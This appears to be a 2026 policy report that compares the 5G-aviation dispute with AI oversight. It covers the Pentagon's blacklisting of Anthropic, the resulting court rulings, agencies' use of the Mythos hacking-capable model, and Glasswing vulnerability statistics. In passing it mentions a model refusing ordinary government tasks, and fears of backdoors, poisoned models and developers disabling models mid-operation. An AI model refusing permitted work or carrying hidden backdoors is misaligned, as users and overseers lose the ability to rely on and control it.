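In a 2020 letter, the Department of Transportation had asked for the locations of transmitters before carriers installed them. Representative Peter DeFazio told the House hearing that the carriers treated this information as proprietary. The carriers had built the towers by the time airlines learned that signals would reach airports.

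Without the data, the two sides could only argue about whether 220 megahertz was enough in general. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof, which more legal argument was unlikely to settle. As the Eno Center described the hearing, the FCC considered 5G safe until someone showed otherwise, while the FAA considered it unsafe until someone ruled out interference.

During the delay in January 2022, the carriers gave the FAA the location and power of transmitters in all 46 launch markets. The agency also arranged for carriers and altimeter manufacturers to exchange data. It could then assess whether a particular altimeter would work on the approach to a particular runway. On 16 January it cleared about 45 per cent of the US commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at many of the affected airports. By 27 January it had cleared about 90 per cent.

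The transmitter data helped, but so did the test results manufacturers were sending in and the buffer zones, which had reduced the signals. The effect of the data was clearest on 28 January, when the FAA announced that more precise transmitter locations had allowed it to shrink the buffer zones, so carriers could turn on more towers. The carriers had withheld the data while sharing seemed to bring them no benefit, but they gained within weeks of sharing.

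The data that carriers reported under their commitments later helped the FAA reject one of the industry's arguments. In 2026 CTIA, the carriers' trade association, argued that the agency did not need to allow for several transmitters leaking power in the same place, because nearly 90 per cent of towers in a survey had only one base station. The FAA checked the reported sites and found more than 230 with three transmitters. It kept the allowance but reduced it slightly.

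### Paying for rights and waiting to use them

The carriers had a reasonable grievance. They had paid for licences on terms that the FCC considered safe, and then objections from another agency, the FAA, stopped them from using those licences in full. In their November 2021 letter, quoted by AppleInsider, they wrote that they remained "confident that 5G poses no risk to air safety". The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that agencies often go outside the normal process to stall FCC decisions that affect the industries those agencies look after.

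The FAA replied that it had raised concerns for years and had asked for a postponement before the auction. The 2020 letter warned that carriers might invest without knowing what restrictions would follow, but the NTIA did not file it, so bidders could not find that warning in the FCC's record.

The FAA also pointed out that 5G and aircraft coexisted in other countries because carriers there used less power around airports. A pilots' union leader told the House hearing that French stations transmitted at a third of the power of American ones, with their antennas pointed down. CTIA's president denied that American 5G was more powerful than 5G anywhere else.

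The restrictions may have done little harm to the carriers' business. Fierce Network reported that analysts at New Street Research expected the November 2021 limits to have no long-term effect on the carriers' 5G business. Still, in 2026 the FAA acknowledged that the dispute had limited deployment around airports and delayed full-power service by more than a year. It expected bidders in a new auction to have "little confidence" in their start dates unless the FAA acted first.

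### Coordinating the second auction

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had been examining how agencies share the airwaves. Its report *Spectrum Management* (2021) called for stronger procedures for resolving possible interference. Together, that report and another from January 2022 made 14 recommendations, including that the FCC and NTIA update the documents that govern their coordination. The agencies generally agreed but had not acted on the recommendations when GAO reviewed them later in 2022.

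In July 2025, Congress ordered the FCC to auction more of the C-band within two years. This time the FCC and FAA prepared their rules together and released them on the same day in July 2026. The new 5G service will come within 60 megahertz of the altimeter band, so aircraft will need better altimeters. Airlines must install them by 30 December 2030, and carriers may begin transmitting the next day. Most other aircraft with altimeters have until October 2034.

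The agencies also settled who would pay. Airlines had paid for the first refit themselves. For the second, winning bidders will fund rebates that the FCC estimates at $3.83 billion to $5.71 billion. American aircraft owners and operators can claim them, but foreign airlines cannot.

The FCC also adopted a permanent limit on leakage close to the carriers' voluntary one. Its 2020 rule had let transmitters send power into the altimeter band at up to −13 dBm per megahertz. The carriers had promised −48, about 3,000 times weaker. The new rule allows −46, or an equivalent limit measured differently, which is slightly looser than the promise but still about 2,000 times stricter than the 2020 rule. The FCC expects no practical effect on existing equipment, so the carriers have probably found their promise easy to keep. The new limit partly grants a petition that an aerospace trade group filed in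 May 2020.

The carriers had some bargaining power because their earlier commitments were due to expire in 2028. Airport executives warned that letting them lapse would endanger air service at 188 airports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless, Aviation Industries Still Disagree on Some Proposed Upper C-band Rules*. The three largest carriers offered to extend the commitments if the FCC adopted the emission limit they preferred, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carriers Want Upper C-band Rules in 60 Days*. The FCC adopted that limit. Fourteen smaller licence holders had also filed extensions by mid-July 2026.

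### Why these promises held, and how AI differs

The carriers made promises that others could measure. Engineers can expose an altimeter to an increasingly strong signal until its readings fail, then set a limit below that point. Testers can similarly measure how well an AI model finds and exploits software flaws, and Executive Order 14409 relies on a threshold of this kind. But there is no agreed unit for how likely a model is to deceive its users or escape control, so a developer's promise to keep that risk low is much harder to check.

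The launch date put pressure on everyone to reach an agreement. If the carriers had switched on their transmitters without one, the FAA would have restricted landings within hours, and the public would have blamed both industries for cancelled flights. AI developers, however, choose their own release dates and can change them. A dangerous model may also cause no visible harm for months, which gives an agency less reason to settle a dispute before release.

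Transmitter locations were also fairly safe to share. They had some commercial value, but a tower near an airport is hard to keep secret once it is built, and its location does not suggest that the carrier did anything wrong. The records that AI testers most want, such as logs of a model misbehaving, may reveal trade secrets and help someone sue the developer.

Finally, both industries were losing out from the dispute, since carriers could not fully use their expensive licences and airlines faced cancellations and the cost of new equipment. An AI developer also loses money when a release is delayed, but much of the harm from a bad release could fall on people who have no part in the negotiations, such as patients at a hospital that hackers use the model to attack. The FAA could bargain on passengers' behalf because it controlled when aircraft could land. CAISI cannot block a release, so it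 has much less to bargain with.

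## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In the 5G dispute, a government agency wanted companies to accept more limits for the sake of safety. In 2026, Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon, its customer, wanted removed. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished the company legally.

### The contract and its two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

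Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. But their terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target and launch a strike without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

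Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. In a January email to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei explained that both limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The negotiations therefore gave the Pentagon safety information as well as contract terms. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

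### The ultimatum and the order to agencies

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a court declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

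He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. His alternative threat was to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the change. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military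 from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He also feared hidden biases and backdoors, and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

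### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two federal laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers. The laws overlap, but their definitions and procedures differ in ways that affected both lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
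| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Safeguards | A written finding and an explanation to Congress | A written finding, and notice to the supplier, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
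| Who reviewed it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require the official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit and that a supplier has 60 days to file one. No other court may review those exclusions, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, so the judge there considered a much broader set of punishments.

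The wording of the definitions helps explain how the courts could disagree. A company that openly trains its AI model to refuse some requests is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. It is easier to argue that the company manipulated its product's design in a way that denies the customer a function, which is closer to the wording of section 4713. But in that section, "otherwise manipulate" follows a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of wrongdoing.

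### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she issued a final ruling on the legality of all three, mostly in Anthropic's favour.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would discourage an ordinarily determined person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way even without that speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Michael's memo had listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Anthropic's restrictions had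 been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

Lin also found no basis for expecting sabotage. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert tampering, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The company gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon installs it, and the government did not contradict this. Government lawyers then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Lin took this change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

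Hegseth had also skipped two safeguards. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while negotiating with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation in 2025. Lin replied that nobody had shown the rule had changed.

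The District Court accepted only part of Anthropic's case. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies on some or all claims because they had taken only temporary steps or none. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to how far the government had gone beyond that.

The evidence about motive is more mixed than Lin's ruling suggests. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected his terms, two days before Amodei publicly refused them. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin pointed out that the dispute was already in the news when Hegseth made his threat, but the contract talks were also failing at the time, so the threat could have been a response to either. Michael's memo supports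 her conclusion better, because he cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

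At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether anyone could be sure what Claude would do. Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion. Katsas wrote the court's opinion, which is among the documents collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not perform as needed, for three reasons:

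- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and its own scientists say that this training makes the model follow principles such as avoiding harm.
- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had recently arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

By this reasoning, a supplier can be a risk even if it plans no harm. The majority also held that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

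Katsas rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. On the speech claim, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). According to the Clearinghouse's summary, her dissent argued that Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have supported the exclusion, so the summary probably omits the word "not". If so, she and Lin both rejected the idea that Anthropic's conduct was a supply-chain risk,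 although they were interpreting different laws.

Two of the majority's reasons look weaker given the facts in Lin's ruling. The refusals that government lawyers cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation seems to have started when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a military software supplier, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Even so, the incident supports part of the Pentagon's case, because it showed that a question about the company's terms could come up during an operation.

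### Where the rulings conflict

The courts could both be right about what their respective laws mean. The D.C. Circuit also had less to justify, since it upheld only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin had to rule on a government-wide ban and an order to private companies that the government admitted had no basis in any statute.

The courts' conclusions about the Constitution are harder to reconcile. The same officials made both designations during the same dispute, yet Lin thought they were punishing criticism and the D.C. Circuit thought they were responding to a rejected contract term. The officials may have had both motives, in which case the legal question would be whether they would have made the same designations without the criticism.

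The courts also differed on when the government had to hear Anthropic's side. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from 18 August about a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That decision required the government to give notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label, unless it could show a need for urgency. In Anthropic's case, a D.C. Circuit panel accepted that the company could object after the designation. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice for an urgent national security reason, but Michael was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which weakens the case for urgency.

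### Appeals and what is now in force

Because Anthropic had to go to two courts, winning in one did not restore its position. After Lin's temporary order in March, the administration removed the labels she had blocked and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer said its ban still stood, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The ban could remain in place because Lin's order did not affect the separate exclusion under section 4713.

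The government said in August that it would appeal Lin's final ruling. It had already appealed her temporary order, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided its own case.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

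By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

| Measure against Anthropic | Position in early December 2026 |
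|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using its technology | Lin ruled that agencies had acted illegally in carrying it out and that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors' dealings with it | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down; the government said it would appeal |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing last reported as undecided |

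Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department conceded that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. It also conceded that the designation would not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors still have reason to be careful, because those concessions concerned section 3252, the law that Lin ruled on, and the exclusion still in force rests on the other law. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)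 that uncertainty for contractors was growing.

### A veto over operations or an open restriction

The Pentagon's best argument applies even if Anthropic is not malicious. Commanders plan operations around tools they expect to work. If a supplier forbids some lawful uses, somebody has to decide whether a particular use is forbidden, perhaps when there is no time to discuss it. Voters can hold elected leaders, but not a company's executives, responsible for how the military uses force. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected to an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

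AI may make this problem worse because a developer can train a restriction into the model. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic's best argument is that a restriction the customer knows about differs from a hidden defect. The customer can test the model, plan around the limits and buy another product for the prohibited tasks. If the military broke the two contractual restrictions, Anthropic could complain or go to court, but it could not stop an operation.

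The Pentagon can answer that training may cause a model to refuse tasks that no contract mentions, as users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found. A commander who knows that a developer has trained its model to avoid harm still does not know exactly which orders the model will refuse. Testing helps, but it cannot cover every situation in a war.

But that is a reason for caution about every AI supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the main danger is that nobody can fully inspect a model, replacing Claude with a competitor's product would do little to reduce it. The Pentagon would gain more from removing the contractual restrictions, because it would at least avoid arguing with its supplier about permitted uses.

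The Pentagon therefore had a good reason to choose another supplier, but much less reason to tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Subcontracting is a harder case. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Lin replied that existing rules limit subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the subcontracting risk.

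### Whether the blacklisting discouraged sharing

Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the government's contradictory actions had burdened the wider industry.

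Evidence in Lin's court showed that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and that one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers.

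This is good evidence that companies were worried and that some changed whom they did business with, but it does not show that any developer gave the government less safety information. The legal test was only whether the punishment would discourage an ordinarily determined person from speaking, and the government did not dispute that it would. Nobody had to prove that a company had withheld a test result or an incident report, and Lin's ruling cites no example of one doing so. The trade associations and AI employees also had an interest in describing the danger as serious.

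Anthropic kept sharing information with the government. In the spring it briefed officials from several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. It may have wanted to repair the relationship, and Lin's temporary order had limited the damage to its business. A smaller developer without such a sought-after model might have stopped sharing.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives developers a more specific reason to be careful about what they reveal. Katsas supported his description of Claude's built-in restrictions with a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei's account of how the company trains the model's "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic had offered these to explain its approach to safety, and the court used them to show why the Pentagon might distrust the product. Another developer could conclude that it is safer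 to disclose less about how it trains its models. There is no evidence yet that any developer has cut back its disclosures for this reason. The court would have known about the contractual restrictions without these explanations, because the Pentagon had negotiated over them.

Anthropic kept the two restrictions, although it expected the full set of punishments to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The case shows that a developer can resist pressure from a powerful customer when it considers a promise central to its purpose. It is weaker evidence about ordinary safety promises, such as how long to test a model, which a company can relax while attracting less attention.

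### One presidential decision or a fight between agencies

The dispute started inside the Pentagon, with Hegseth's contract policy and Michael's negotiations. Hegseth had threatened to keep Anthropic from working with other agencies, but section 3252 gave him no power to do that. Trump's order extended the dispute to the whole federal government.

Agencies then followed the president's lead. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "per POTUS" (the president). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using them. The court record contains no earlier warning from any of these agencies that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. A few other agencies took only temporary steps, and Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence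 against four defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

This fits Krasner's view, that presidents are responsible for what their agencies do, better than Allison's account of bargaining between officials. In the strangest episode, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk while continuing to negotiate with it. Even that does not show two offices at odds, because Michael both wrote the risk memo and sent the friendly email two days later. He may have used the designation as a bargaining tactic to get the terms he wanted.

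Bureaucratic politics may have mattered more in deciding who assessed the risk. Michael wrote the assessment himself, although the rules gave that step to the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating with Anthropic and might have judged the company differently. But the court record does not show that the intelligence office disagreed with him or tried to take part.

The government's united front did not last long after Lin's March order freed agencies from Trump's instruction, because several of them wanted Mythos.

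## Agencies that sought Anthropic's Mythos model during the blacklisting

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, five weeks after Hegseth signed the supply-chain-risk designation. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic found that it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Several parts of the government wanted it for that reason, including the NSA, which is part of the department that had blacklisted the company.

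### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of flaws that Mythos found. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The video software FFmpeg had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Mythos made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance.

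Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that outside testers saw a similar improvement. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

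Criminals and foreign spies could use the same abilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It therefore kept Mythos from the public and created Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This was meant to give them time to fix flaws in their software before other developers produced similar models. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, noted reports that three people had gained unauthorised access despite the restrictions.

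The limited release also changed Anthropic's bargaining position. In February the Pentagon had threatened to stop doing business with the company, but by April federal agencies needed Anthropic's agreement to use a model they could not get elsewhere.

### Who received it and who went without

Much of what is known about government access comes from people who would not give their names.

| Body | Position in April 2026 | Later position | Basis |
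|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos by 19 April | Reports of its use continued into June | Two unnamed sources in April |
| Other parts of the Pentagon | Some use | Unknown | One unnamed source |
| CAISI | Testing Mythos | Unknown | Press reports |
| CISA | Had a briefing but no access on 21 April | Full access by mid-June | An Anthropic official for the briefing; two unnamed people for each report on access |
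| Treasury | Negotiating for access | Unknown | Press report |
| ONCD | Its director was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies | Had not given CISA clear rules for using Mythos by mid-June | Press report in April; an unnamed official in June |
| Office of Management and Budget | Preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos | Unknown | Press reports |

The White House was negotiating with Anthropic by 16 April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The next day Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the next steps would probably concern departments other than the Pentagon.

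The same article reported that the NSA was already using the model. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). It is also unclear how the NSA was using Mythos. Most organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses, but an intelligence agency could also use it to break into other people's systems.

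CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had to wait for access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic official, the company had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department. A briefing would not let CISA's staff use the model to look for flaws themselves. Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Anthropic may have left CISA out, or the depleted agency may have been slow to ask.

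CISA received full access about seven weeks later, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By then, technology officials elsewhere in the government had complained privately that ONCD had not told them enough about how to use the model. Britain's intelligence agencies, by contrast, said they had access through a single body, the AI Security Institute.

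At about the same time, the Commerce Department was restricting Anthropic's newer models. On 12 June its export-control bureau told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, its public version. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported that another company had apparently warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The administration's allies denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the order. The warning shows that officials can also learn about a developer's weaknesses from other companies, which makes hiding them riskier.

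### Whether Anthropic shared less or more

Anthropic was already sharing a good deal before the designation. NIST had access to its major new models, the Pentagon and cloud providers tested the versions the military used, and Amodei had explained to Michael where the models might fail.

After the designation, Anthropic briefed two civilian departments about Mythos, and CAISI reportedly tested the model. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos even though it did not plan to release the model to the public. When it launched Project Glasswing, it promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published an update after 45 days. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations to the project in June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. By July it had also committed to give federal officials advance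 access to threat intelligence.

One would expect the opposite if punishment had made Anthropic stop volunteering information. But Mythos was much better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models, so the company would have had good reason to warn officials even without its dispute with the Pentagon. Without a similar model from before the dispute, it is hard to tell whether the dispute or Mythos's hacking ability affected how much Anthropic told officials.

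Anthropic gave agencies different access to Mythos, apparently without favouring the friendliest ones. The NSA's parent department was fighting Anthropic in court, yet the NSA had Mythos weeks before CISA, which had no known dispute with the company. The NSA's skill at finding flaws more likely explains its earlier access, although the agency may simply have asked sooner.

There is also little sign that Anthropic played agencies off against each other. Axios' account of the 17 April meeting mentions no offer of Mythos in return for help against the Pentagon. However, the talks were private, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding allies at the White House.

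The idea that Anthropic shared more to win allies fits the dates better. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion, and nine days later Amodei discussed Mythos with the president's chief of staff. Some officials wanted the dispute to end so they could use Anthropic's tools. But many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the public launch, so Anthropic was probably planning the limited release by the time of the designation. It may have used Mythos to repair its relations with the government without planning the release for that purpose.

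Anthropic's openness about Mythos is weak evidence that it would be equally open about its own failures. Mythos mostly found flaws in other companies' software, and reporting those made Anthropic look useful. An incident report about one of Anthropic's own models misbehaving would give officials who distrusted the company another argument for excluding it.

### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic's partners search their own software for flaws and usually fix them themselves. Anthropic also uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It sends some of the results to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw and, if it is real, write a report for the maintainers. It sends other results directly to maintainers, sometimes because they asked for everything at once.

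On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The stages overlap only partly, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Anthropic also had not yet reported many of the flaws the firms had confirmed.

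The dashboard includes a ledger of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It hides the details of each flaw at first and publishes them later, so that attackers cannot use the ledger as a guide. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193, and the remaining 2,073 were duplicates or findings it had withdrawn.

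According to *Glasswing* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, Garrity's figure of 217 is so much lower than Anthropic's 629 because it includes only the flaws that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them by Anthropic's count, and about one in 23 by Garrity's.

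The two counts also differ on recent progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in November than in September. Anthropic's total rose by 208 over the same two months, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported for September. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither is a neutral judge of the project.

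Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic estimated that the project had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That estimate relies partly on a survey of partners and counts discoveries rather than repairs. The public ledger therefore covers only a small part of Glasswing's work.

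### Why so few have fixes

The main cause is probably a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws. Anthropic identified this problem in May, when some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. In October, it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Outside experts agreed that repair was the harder part, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

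Poor reports make the shortage worse, because volunteers who have to disprove false alarms have less time for real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

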